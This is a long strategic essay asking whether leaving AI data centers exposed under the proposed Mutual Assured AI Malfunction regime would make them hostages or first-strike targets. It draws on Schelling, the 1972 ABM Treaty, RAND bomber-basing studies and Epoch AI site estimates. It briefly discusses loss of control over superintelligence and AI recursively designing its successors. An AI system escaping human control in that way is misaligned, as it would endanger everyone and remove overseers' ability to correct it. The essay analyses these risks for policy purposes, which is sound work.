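# Exposed AI Data Centers: Hostages or First-Strike Targets?

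## Exposed AI data centers and the two nuclear comparisons

An AI data center is a building, or a cluster of buildings on one campus, full of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest cost tens of billions of dollars and can draw more electricity than the city of San Diego. They stand in the open, where satellites photograph them and missiles could reach them. Some strategists want rival great powers to agree to leave them exposed. They reason that if neither the United States nor China can shield its data centers, each could always stop the other from racing alone to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

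An understanding not to bury, armour or hide data centers (agreed exposure, for short) is modelled on Cold War nuclear strategy. Many strategists of that period thought exposed cities made war less likely, because a government that could not protect its people would not dare to start one. They thought exposed bombers and missiles made war more likely, because each side might hope to destroy the other's on the ground by attacking first. Data centers have something in common with both the cities and the weapons.

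### Compute, training and weights

In AI, *compute* means the specialised chips and data centers that models depend on. A model starts as an enormous set of random numbers. In training, the chips pass text and other data through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers a little at a time to improve the output. Training a leading model can take many thousands of chips weeks or months. The final numbers are the *model weights*.

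After training a model, the operator runs it by loading its weights onto chips, which use them to answer questions or carry out tasks. One copy needs few chips, but a company with millions of customers needs many, as would a government running large numbers of AI agents. Enough capable agents would rival a skilled workforce, so in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a nation's power to depend on how many chips it has as well as on how good its models are.

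A model's weights are a file that its owner can copy and move elsewhere, but the chips, power lines and cooling equipment stay where they are. An attack that wrecked a data center would therefore destroy the means to train the next model and to run many copies of the current one, though the current model might survive on a disk in another state.

The same site can do both jobs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, notes that companies use these data centers to experiment on, train and deploy models. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) cautions that a whole site may not serve a single training run, because an operator can divide it among many users and tasks. A foreign government viewing a campus from above would learn much about its size but little about what the chips were doing.

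### How large and how concentrated the sites are

Epoch AI builds its estimates from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, so a fair amount of information about the world's largest AI sites is already public. Its latest figures cover 99 data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of "IT power", the capacity that serves only the computing hardware. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is about 11 gigawatts. The table shows Epoch AI's five largest sites by power and one Chinese site, whose figures come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

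| Site | Owner | IT power (megawatts) | Compute (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 |

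These numbers are approximate. Epoch AI estimates that about 80 percent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and its coverage is incomplete. Even so, the five American sites account for more than a quarter of the power at all 99 sites. The 86 sites in the dataset in September 2026 held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

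At New Carlisle, for example, crews began clearing farm-sized tracts in February 2024, and the first seven buildings were running sixteen months later. Eighteen are running now, and another fourteen are due in 2028. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) puts the capital cost so far at $39.3 billion. The AI company Anthropic uses the chips. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months, and Epoch AI observes that more capacity in one place makes it easier to train more capable models.

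A strike on one of these sites would not necessarily hit all of a leading developer's compute, which can be spread across several campuses. New Carlisle is part of Amazon's Project Rainier, and Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Rainier extends across three states, whereas most very large clusters occupy one building or a few close together. Most AI compute probably does not go to the developers of the most advanced models, as Epoch AI has argued, so much of what an attacker could hit would have little to do with a race to superintelligence.

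On public figures, the United States also has far more exposed computing capacity than China. Horinger has about one eighteenth of the capacity of Colossus 2. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, which Epoch AI put at roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, has less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity. China may have large sites that outside researchers have missed.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

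Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the case for leaving all this exposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, now leads AI at Meta. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after suffering an attack.

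Their argument starts from what a government would fear if a rival were close to superintelligence. If the rival succeeded and kept control of the system, it could speed up every kind of military research at once and might find a way to neutralise other countries' nuclear weapons, which would give it what Hendrycks and colleagues call a strategic monopoly. If it lost control, everyone would be in danger, including the rival. Both outcomes threaten the government's survival, so it has reason to disable the project before it finishes. Any major power can reason this way about any other, so each must expect sabotage if it bids for dominance, and that expectation is supposed to deter it.

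They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research entirely and design their own successors. They imagine a single AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, it would fit a decade of AI development into one year, and a small lead could become impossible to overcome.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term *maiming attack* for any action against a rival's AI project, and they rank these actions from mild to severe on an escalation ladder. The lowest rung is espionage. The second is covert sabotage, which degrades a project without revealing that anyone has interfered. The third is open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them, and the fourth is physical attacks on the same facilities. The top rung is broader hostilities, in which a state attacks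 many data centers at once or threatens things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and they want states to improve their means of cyberattack partly to avoid the need for missiles. They also want governments to discuss the ladder openly, so that a limited act of sabotage is not mistaken for the start of a war.

All of this requires data centers to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues contend that they will, at least for now. Above-ground sites have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and push costs into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. But they worry that even a rumour of fortification might persuade a rival that a bid for dominance had begun, so they recommend formal understandings not to fortify. They cite as precedent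 the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles.

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose measures to keep the standoff from escalating. They say states should stop chip smuggling, so that the power to build dangerous systems stays with governments that respond to threats rationally. States should also open their data centers to some form of inspection, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules, so that rivals can leave ordinary commercial services alone. Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to give states time to reach agreements they can verify, and do not expect it to last for decades.

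Data centers are vulnerable today, and proponents of MAIM think it already describes the position of the great powers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) therefore say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty. This description is easy to confuse with a recommendation that states promise to stay vulnerable. No states have made such a promise.

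The United States and China have agreed to something more modest. In September 2026 they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the name makes the dialogue sound more ambitious than it is.) ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Such a channel might help after an act of sabotage, but it doesn't limit how either country protects its chips.

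Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions protecting data centers. Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead, which is hard to reconcile with a bargain meant to prevent either side from pulling ahead.

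### The vocabulary of deterrence

A *first strike* is a surprise attack meant to cripple an enemy's forces before they can act, such as a nuclear attack on bombers parked at their bases. A *second strike* is the retaliation that follows, for instance by a submarine that was at sea when the attack came. A state whose forces can survive a surprise attack and retaliate has a *second-strike capability*.

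Strategists also sort attacks by motive. A state makes a *pre-emptive strike* because it believes the other side is about to attack. The usual example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force on the ground in June 1967. A *preventive strike* aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb.

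MAIM's proponents do not distinguish prevention from preemption. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes maiming as preventive sabotage, while Hendrycks and Khoja call it preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear development. By the usual definitions, an attack on an unfinished AI project is preventive because no attack is imminent. The government ordering it could still see it as preemptive if its intelligence services reported that a rival was weeks from superintelligence and that the chance to act was closing.

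*Deterrence by punishment* discourages an act by threatening to hurt the actor afterwards, as when the United States threatened to devastate the Soviet Union if it attacked. *Deterrence by denial* discourages an act by making it likely to fail. For example, an air force that parks its planes in concrete shelters gives an enemy less reason to raid the airfield. MAD is deterrence by punishment, while MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, since the racing state stands to lose the project itself. Hendrycks and Khoja insist that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. It involves punishment only at the top of the ladder, where states threaten assets unrelated to AI.

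*Crisis stability* means that neither side gains by attacking first, even when it fears attack. It is high between two countries that keep their nuclear missiles on well-hidden submarines, because neither could disarm the other by attacking first.

A *countervalue* attack targets what a society values, such as its cities and economy, while a *counterforce* attack targets an enemy's military forces, above all its nuclear weapons.

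### Cities or silos

When Hendrycks and colleagues argue against fortifying data centers, they treat them like cities under the ABM Treaty, which left populations open to a countervalue attack. Many strategists credited that arrangement with stability, and the proposal relies on the same effect. But their advice on where to build data centers follows the precedent of missile silos and command posts, which the superpowers put far from major population centers. Hendrycks and colleagues call this principle "city avoidance" and recommend remote sites for large AI data centers so that a maiming attack would not endanger cities.

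Building data centers in remote places is humane advice, but it makes them less like the exposed cities they were supposed to resemble. Such a city could serve as a *hostage*. It was valuable and within a rival's reach, but it was safe as long as its owner behaved, and destroying it would bring the attacker no military advantage. A missile silo in empty country was a *first-strike target*, because losing it in a surprise attack would weaken its owner's power to fight or strike back. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to the second description when they criticize proposals for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. They picture a desert compound "easily observed by satellite and vulnerable to preemptive attack", and they predict that China would not wait for it to succeed. In their account, China is alarmed mainly by the compound's purpose. But their siting advice, together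 with a ban on fortification, would also make every large data center isolated and visible.

Siting is only part of the difficulty. Under MAD, the exposed targets were cities, which would be destroyed only after someone had started a war, and the danger came from weapons kept elsewhere. Under MAIM, the data center is both the exposed target and the thing rivals fear. A state would attack it before its owner had attacked anyone, because of what the chips inside might be about to produce.

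Hendrycks and Khoja call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical" and say that the argument for MAIM rests on the particular features of AI, so a mismatch with the nuclear case does not by itself refute them. That is fair, but it also means that they cannot assume the stability of exposed cities carries over to chips. Someone has to show that if two rivals agreed to leave their AI data centers open to attack, those data centers would be hostages that gave each side a reason for restraint, rather than first-strike targets that gave each side a reason to attack before the other did.

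## Cities as hostages

The American economist Thomas Schelling made the best-known argument that undefended cities can keep the peace. Hostile governments have no common court to enforce their promises, and each may be able to cheat without the other noticing. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) looked for arrangements that could hold between parties who did not trust each other at all. One of the oldest was the exchange of hostages. A king whose son is held by an enemy has a reason to keep his word, and the enemy knows it.

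In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) suggested that ancient despots may have understood better than modern governments how to calm relations with people they hated. They swapped hostages and even spies, drank wine from the same glass, and met in public so that neither side could massacre the other. None of this required goodwill, though Schelling thought exchanging a son for a daughter might let a little affection grow in later generations.

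Schelling updated the custom by imagining that every American five-year-old went to kindergarten in Russia, with each new class arriving before the last one left. He saw not the slightest chance that the United States would then start a nuclear war there. But Soviet missiles could reach undefended American children at home just as well. A country that gives up defending its population therefore hands over hostages without moving anyone. If both countries do this, the "balance of terror" amounts to what Schelling called "a total exchange of all conceivable hostages".

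Schelling said the analogy holds only if both sides have a second-strike capability. The bargain he described also covered only a massive surprise attack, and he warned that sheltering civilians might make sense for other reasons, such as a limited war or mischief by a third country.

### Weapons that hurt only people

By this argument, weapons that can only kill civilians can be safer for both sides than weapons that can destroy other weapons. Schelling explained why with the Old West revolver, which let either of two men kill the other but did not ensure that both would die. Whoever fired first lived, so each man had a reason to fire early and knew that the other did too. If both had been sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would have gained by drawing first.

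A missile accurate enough to hit an enemy's missile silo is most useful if its owner fires it before the enemy launches the missile inside. An inaccurate missile on a hidden submarine can destroy a city but not a silo, so its owner gains nothing by firing early. The owner can also wait without losing the missile, because the enemy cannot find the submarine. Schelling called a weapon that could hurt only people "profoundly defensive".

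This reasoning led Schelling to some odd conclusions. He agreed that the US Navy had to keep searching urgently for better ways to detect submarines, but he thought Americans should also hope that the problem had no solution. If Soviet submarines were safe, the Soviet government would have one less reason to strike first out of fear. The strategist Bernard Brodie had suggested that deterrence might even call for "super-dirty bombs", which spread extra radioactive fallout, so that an enemy would dread the few that survived its attack. Schelling accepted that the reasoning supported this.

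The same logic put protecting bombers ahead of protecting cities, the reverse of the usual priorities. Nobody can hide Chicago or bury it in a blast-proof cavern, and a defence with an even chance of saving it from a very large bomb would be little comfort. But a defence that saved a large fraction of the bombers might be all the country needed, because the survivors could still ruin the attacker. Schelling reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack might be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 percent chance of survival. For readers who thought American bombers were already safe, he cited Albert Wohlstetter's 1959 essay on their vulnerability.

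The moral objection to holding cities hostage is that their people have done nothing wrong. Children in Chicago and Leningrad did not choose their governments' policies or agree to serve as hostages for them. A government that prepares to kill them if its threat fails intends, conditionally, to commit mass murder. The Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin touched on this when he defended anti-missile systems as "designed not to kill people but to preserve human lives". Supporters of deterrence reply that governments make the threat so that they never have to carry it out, and that a defence which made war more likely could lead to more deaths than it prevented. That is a serious answer while deterrence works, but once it failed, retaliation would save nobody. If data centers could replace cities as hostages, the threat would at least fall mainly on machines.

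### What makes a good hostage

Schelling did not draw up a list of requirements, but his examples and warnings imply five:

- The owner values the hostage highly, and the holder knows it.
- Destroying the hostage does not disarm its owner.
- The hostage gives leverage only while it is intact.
- Each side holds a hostage of comparable worth.
- The means of punishing survive any attack.

Schelling worried that outsiders cannot tell how much a ruler values a hostage. A king may send his daughter to an enemy's court and still fail to convince the enemy that he does not secretly dislike her. Cities raise this doubt less sharply, since a government that lost them would lose most of its economy, and perhaps its grip on power, along with the people. Still, Schelling thought that even if fear for Russian children did restrain the Soviet government, it could hardly prove this to Americans.

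Destroying most cities would also have been militarily useless, at least in a short nuclear war. Bombing Chicago would not have stopped the missiles in North Dakota from launching. Capitals were a partial exception, because the people who would order retaliation worked there. Declassified documents in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) show that in January 1970 Walter Slocombe, a US National Security Council staff member, noted that a missile defence of Washington could give leaders more time to issue attack orders and relocate. Other officials doubted this, but to the extent that Slocombe was right, Washington was a worse hostage than Chicago.

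The requirement about leverage comes from Schelling's point that a threat is worthless without a promise. If a government expects to lose its cities whatever it does, it has no reason to behave. He illustrated this with a small game, which the table below applies to hostages. The payoffs are his, and higher numbers are better.

| | Holder spares the hostage | Holder destroys the hostage |
|---|---|---|
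| **Owner attacks** | Owner 5, holder 2 | Owner 1, holder 1 |
| **Owner refrains** | Owner 4, holder 4 | Owner 0, holder 5 |

If the holder has made no commitments and the owner attacks, the holder does better by sparing the hostage (2) than by destroying it (1), so the owner can attack and collect 5. Committing only to destroy the hostage after an attack does not deter the owner, because the holder still prefers to destroy it when the owner refrains (5 rather than 4). The owner would then get 1 from attacking and 0 from refraining, so it attacks. To deter the owner, the holder must also commit to sparing the hostage if the owner refrains, which raises the owner's payoff from refraining to 4.

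The promise is necessary because the holder gets a reward of 5 for destroying the hostage of an owner who has behaved. It is hard to see what that reward would be when the hostage is a city. Flattening Chicago would have done nothing for Soviet security and would have brought on American retaliation, so a Soviet promise to spare it was easy to believe. Promises to spare missile silos are hard to believe because the reward for breaking them is obvious: every missile destroyed on the ground is one fewer that can be launched at the attacker.

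The hostages were of comparable worth because each superpower had great cities within the other's reach. If only one side's cities had been exposed, only that side would have had a reason for restraint. Schelling thought one-sided hostages could still be useful, since a government might calm a frightened enemy by giving hostages and receiving none. The two sides need to exchange roughly equal hostages only if the aim is to restrain both.

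Cities differ most from princes in the last requirement, that the means of punishing survive. A king who holds an enemy's son in his own castle can harm the boy even after losing a battle. A government that holds an enemy's cities hostage from thousands of miles away can harm them only with its bombers and missiles. Cities could therefore be hostages only as long as the weapons aimed at them could survive a surprise attack, which is why Schelling cared so much about bombers and submarines.

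Human hostages did well on most of these points and still sometimes failed. In 1526 Francis I of France, then a prisoner of the Emperor Charles V, secured his release by promising to give up Burgundy and sending his two eldest sons to Spain as hostages. They were clearly valuable to him, since one was his heir. Their absence did not weaken the French army, and Charles held them securely. The exchange was one-sided, because Charles gave no hostages. Once free, Francis kept Burgundy. Charles held the boys until 1530 but did not kill them. Killing them would have gained him nothing, and he eventually released them for a large ransom.

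Francis had presumably guessed that Charles would not carry out his worst threat, and a hostage is of limited use against someone who thinks that. Schelling quotes a nineteenth-century history of India on the Bhats and Charans, revered bards who had solved this problem. They guaranteed agreements between chiefs by threatening to wound or kill themselves if a chief broke his word. They had a reputation for never hesitating, and the prospect of being responsible for a bard's injury or death usually persuaded the chief to comply. Nuclear governments were closer to Charles's position. It was never certain that a president whose own cities lay in ruins would see any point in destroying someone else's, so deterrence relied on the enemy being unwilling to take the risk.

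### The 1972 ABM Treaty

By the late 1960s both superpowers were developing anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors meant to destroy incoming warheads in flight. If either country had built a nationwide defence that worked, its cities would no longer have been hostages. On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*. Each country agreed not to defend its whole territory against missiles or lay the groundwork for doing so.

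The treaty allowed each country two defended areas, one around the capital and one around a field of silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Each area could have a radius of 150 kilometres and up to 100 interceptors. The two had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not merge into a regional shield. According to the summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, each country thus left the other's retaliatory missiles able to get through. In 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev cut this to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow, and the United States kept a site near Grand Forks, North Dakota, which guarded missile silos until Congress shut it down soon afterwards.

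Other articles kept the two countries from getting around the limits. Neither could develop interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of a country and face outward, where they would be little help in defending the interior. Each side could check on the other by satellite, and both agreed not to interfere with the satellites or deliberately hide things from them.

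A hundred interceptors could do little to protect a city from a superpower. In its letter submitting the treaty to Nixon, the Department of State (1972) counted 1,054 American ICBM launchers and about 1,618 Soviet ones, and each side had hundreds more missiles on submarines. The Moscow system might have helped against a small attack by China, Britain or France. But in 1970 the CIA noted that Soviet planners had scaled it back, probably because they recognised that a determined American attack would overwhelm it. Moscow was therefore nearly as exposed as other cities, although it was the only one that still had a permitted defence.

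The treaty did not restrict other kinds of protection. Either government could dig fallout shelters, and both kept putting missiles in concrete silos and on submarines. An agreement to leave data centers exposed would be much stricter in this respect, because the superpowers never promised to expose the forces that the other side feared.

Schelling's reasoning offers one explanation of why the treaty let a site guard missiles. Interceptors around silos would help some missiles survive to retaliate, which would keep the enemy's cities hostage. The capital site also fits this reasoning, if Slocombe was right that it would give leaders time to respond. American policy had already moved in this direction. At the White House's *Press Conference No. 4* (1969), Nixon announced that he would substantially modify Sentinel, the missile defence programme he had inherited. The new version, Safeguard,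 shifted emphasis from defending cities to defending retaliatory forces. The deputy defence secretary, David Packard, told Nixon that month that Safeguard's "orientation is not toward protection of major cities", according to notes of a White House meeting printed in Foreign Relations of the United States.

But the documents in Burr's collection show that bargaining and domestic politics also did much to shape the treaty. In April 1970 American negotiators offered a deal under which each side could defend only its capital. Burr suspects that the White House expected a refusal, which would have helped it ask Congress for more Safeguard sites. Instead the Soviet delegation showed interest, which was awkward because Congress was paying for sites beside missile fields in North Dakota and Montana and had little interest in defending Washington. In March 1971 the Americans proposed four missile-field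 sites for themselves and one Soviet site at Moscow, which the Soviet side thought absurd. The Americans later reduced their demand to three sites, then two. The Soviet negotiators responded by proposing that each country defend its capital and one missile field, and the treaty allowed this.

The missile-field sites would not have protected much. In January 1971, two members of the staff of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, calculated that, against the worst threat they foresaw for 1979, all four sites would save only about ten more missiles than no defence. That August, Kissinger admitted privately that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites". He said that the administration had asked Congress for them and that they put pressure on the Soviet Union to negotiate. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from Kissinger's office, predicted that critics would call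 the resulting missile defence "worthless".

The treaty is what Schelling's theory would recommend, but partly by accident. In public, Kissinger defended it mostly as a way to slow the arms race, since each side would otherwise build more missiles to get past the other's interceptors. The explicit ban on nationwide defence, which made hostages of the cities, came from a Soviet proposal that the Americans readily accepted. The clearest sign of Schelling's reasoning is a formal statement by the head of the American delegation on 9 May 1972. The Department of State's letter quotes him as saying that later talks should reduce threats to the survival of "our respective strategic retaliatory forces". He wanted to protect the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate against the United States as well as America's own ability to retaliate.

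### Whether the superpowers accepted it

A government that accepted an exchange of hostages would stop trying to disarm the other side. The United States kept planning attacks on Soviet forces, and after 1972 it spent heavily on weapons suited to such attacks. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin (2026) lists the MX missile, the submarine-launched Trident D-5, the Pershing II, cruise missiles and the B-1 bomber, and says their accuracy, stealth and speed arguably worked against stability. In Schelling's terms, a weapon that could destroy Soviet missiles before launch might free American cities from Soviet threats while leaving Soviet cities as exposed as before. Nixon, who signed the 1972 ABM Treaty, wanted nuclear superiority and did not believe the core of the argument for stability.

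Gavin's main explanation is that the United States had allies to protect. To defend West Germany against larger Soviet-led armies, Washington had to threaten to use nuclear weapons first. West Germans had reason to wonder whether an American president would risk Chicago for them, and if they had decided he would not, they might have built their own nuclear weapons. The more openly the United States accepted that its own cities were hostages, the less credible its promise to defend them became. Schelling observed that American troops stationed in Europe were also a kind of hostage, since their presence made it hard for the United States to stay out of a war there, and that their wives and children may have been even more persuasive. But in Gavin's account, this was never enough to reassure the allies, and American governments kept seeking an advantage over the Soviet Union.

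Gavin also finds a conflict within Schelling's work. In July 1961, while the Soviet Union was threatening the Western position in Berlin, Schelling sent President Kennedy a memo on how to use nuclear weapons if a war over the city went badly. He advised a few detonations to send Soviet leaders a message, with the destruction of the target "incidental". The aim was to frighten them by raising the risk of a general war. Paul Nitze, then a senior Pentagon official, later objected that if the United States used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, and that somebody would eventually choose a full first strike instead. Gavin asks how the same man could recommend both making nuclear war less likely and using the danger of it as a tool of policy.

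The two recommendations are less contradictory than they look, because a demonstration shot frightens people only if their cities are still exposed. Someone who holds a hostage can demand to be left alone or demand something else he wants, and Schelling treated deterrence and extortion as closely related. Exposure gives each side leverage but doesn't determine how either will use it. Under a deal to leave data centers open to attack, a government could threaten a rival's chips to stop a race to superintelligence, and it could make the same threat in a dispute over trade or Taiwan.

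In *Hope Springs Eternal*, Caroline Milne (2017) uses archival evidence to examine whether the two superpowers accepted mutual vulnerability. By her definition, a state accepts it if it expects the condition to last and seeks only a second-strike capability, without first-strike weapons or perfect defences. She finds that the technical basis for a durable balance existed by the early-to-mid 1960s, but that neither government ever reached a clear or constant consensus that it would last. Each kept trying to escape by building new weapons or changing its strategy. Milne notes that other scholars, including the political scientist Emanuel Adler, argue that both superpowers came to accept their situation as permanent, and that this understanding led to the first serious arms control treaties.

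Defenders of the hostage idea can accept most of Milne's evidence, because undefended cities remain hostages even if their governments resent it. The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* argues that without effective national defences, mutual assured destruction gave each side reason not to attack first. Some of the best evidence that this mattered comes from a sceptic, Kissinger. In May 1969 he advised Nixon that a complete ban on missile defences was probably not in America's interest, because it would strengthen the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate after an American first strike. He thought the damage the Soviets could do would probably affect a president's resolve in a crisis. Kissinger saw this as a drawback, but it is the effect that hostages are supposed to have. In 2013, Schelling still called the policy "sensible, simple, and effective".

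This reply defends mutual vulnerability better than it defends the treaty. Gavin points out that few American experts expected the Soviet missile defences to work. If the defences did not work, Soviet cities would have stayed exposed without any agreement. He also notes that the superpowers reached their basic understanding over Germany in 1963, when the United States was still far ahead in nuclear arms, and that relations soured in the 1970s, after the treaty. Schelling had never claimed that hostages would make enemies friendly. But if technology left cities vulnerable with or without the treaty, the treaty achieved less than its reputation suggests. Perhaps it spared both sides the expense and alarm of trying to defend their cities.

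The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed either country to withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice, arguing that the United States and Russia no longer needed to base their relationship on their ability to destroy each other and that the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue states". The United States formally withdrew on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

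The United States and China, whose data centers are now at issue, have never had an equivalent treaty. Milne interviewed experts and former officials from both countries in the years before 2017. Most seemed to regard mutual nuclear vulnerability as a current fact but were much less sure it would last. Her calculations suggested that the much larger American arsenal might still limit the damage from a Chinese attack under certain conditions. The U.S. government had not officially decided whether to accept being vulnerable to China.

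## Bomber bases and missile silos as first-strike targets

A country's exposed cities deter it from attacking only if the weapons aimed at them would survive a surprise attack. In the early 1950s a group at RAND, a research organisation in California that worked mainly for the US Air Force, concluded that most American bombers might not survive one. The bombers could devastate the Soviet Union once they were in the air, but a few dozen atomic bombs might have wrecked most of them on the ground.

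RAND came to this conclusion while studying a question about airfields. According to RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), the work began in the summer of 1951 to answer questions from the Air Force's headquarters staff, and the chief of staff, General Vandenberg, had it sped up the next year. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician, led the work. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) set out to find which system of bases would give the bombers of 1956 to 1961 the most striking power. Their answer depended heavily on the damage a Soviet first strike might do to the bases.

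### Where to put the bombers

The bombers belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the Air Force responsible for long-range nuclear attack. SAC expected to have about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers, including reconnaissance versions, and 300 larger B-36s by 1956. A B-47 could attack a target about 3,200 kilometres away and return without refuelling. But the Soviet industrial heartland was at least 6,100 kilometres from the nearest base in the United States by routes that avoided the strongest Soviet defences. SAC therefore planned to keep most B-47s at home in peacetime and fly them to bases in Britain, Morocco and elsewhere when war began. The bombers would operate from those bases and return to them between attacks.

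Wohlstetter and his colleagues compared a better-defended version of this plan with three alternatives. SAC could operate from overseas bases farther from the Soviet Union, from the United States with refuelling in the air, or from the United States with brief refuelling stops overseas. For each system they worked out the combined effect of four distances: from the base to the targets, to the best places to cross Soviet defences, to American supplies, and to the airfields from which Soviet bombers could attack the base.

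A bomber force that relied on flying tankers cost more the farther it was from its targets. At a radius of 7,800 kilometres it cost five times as much as at the B-47's unrefuelled radius, and at 9,600 kilometres it cost ten times as much. A refuelling base overseas added only about 15 percent to the three-year cost of running a bomber wing, while full operating bases overseas added more than 50 percent because they needed workshops, housing, stores and transport. If the Soviet Union had been able only to defend itself, fighting from overseas would have been a reasonable choice, though not the cheapest.

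Bases close enough to attack Soviet targets easily were also easy for Soviet aircraft to attack. About two-thirds of the Strategic Air Command's overseas bases were within range of Soviet light jet bombers. Wohlstetter and colleagues thought that keeping the whole force forward, "at all times poised to spring", would invite its destruction. They compared such a force to the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, whose position had attracted the Japanese attack it was supposed to deter.

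### The attack that RAND assumed

Air Force intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have enough nuclear material by 1956 for about 400 bombs of 100 kilotons, each six or seven times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The true number might be half or double that. To carry them, the Soviet air force would have about 1,000 medium bombers, mostly TU-4s, copies of an American bomber from the Second World War. A TU-4 could reach the United States only on a one-way mission or by refuelling on the way.

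When a war began, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) would have had its entire atomic striking force on fewer than 30 bases, so attacking bombers would have had few targets to hit. The aircraft were also easy to damage. At most bases, a 40-kiloton bomb would have destroyed or seriously damaged at least 80 percent of those parked in the open, even if it had only an even chance of landing within 1.2 kilometres of its aiming point.

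Bomber losses in the United States depended mostly on warning. Wohlstetter and colleagues estimated that 120 bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers if the radar network was no better than planned for 1956. With adequate warning, crews could fly most of the aircraft away, and losses would fall below 20 percent. A smaller and clumsier attack, with 30 to 60 bombs, would destroy 20 to 30 percent even if the Strategic Air Command's evacuation plan worked. If 50 to 100 Soviet bombers flew in low through gaps in the radar, losses might exceed 70 percent.

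Evacuation hardly helped bombers at overseas bases. Many bases would have no more than 45 minutes' warning of a high-altitude attack and 15 minutes' warning of a low-altitude one, and crews could not keep evacuating for every suspicious aircraft while preparing for their own missions. As many as three days might pass between the first B-47s landing overseas and the first American strike. A large atomic attack during that time could destroy three-quarters of the aircraft overseas.

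The researchers combined all this to calculate what each system would need to destroy a set of Soviet industrial targets while under attack itself. The table shows the share of each system's required B-47s that would be lost on the ground in attacks with 30, 120 and 240 bombs. Costs are in billions of dollars over three years and exclude what the Air Force already had.

| Base system | Lost on the ground: 30 bombs | 120 bombs | 240 bombs | Cost: 30 bombs | 120 bombs | 240 bombs |
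|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight from overseas bases near the Soviet Union | 30% | 54% | 70% | 28.4 | 42.5 | 59.8 |
| Fight from overseas bases farther back | 9% | 39% | – | 32.0 | 50.2 | – |
| US bases, refuelling in the air | 1% | 14% | 38% | 36.0 | 41.8 | 59.6 |
| US bases, refuelling on the ground overseas | 3% | 24% | 40% | 18.3 | 22.3 | 30.2 |

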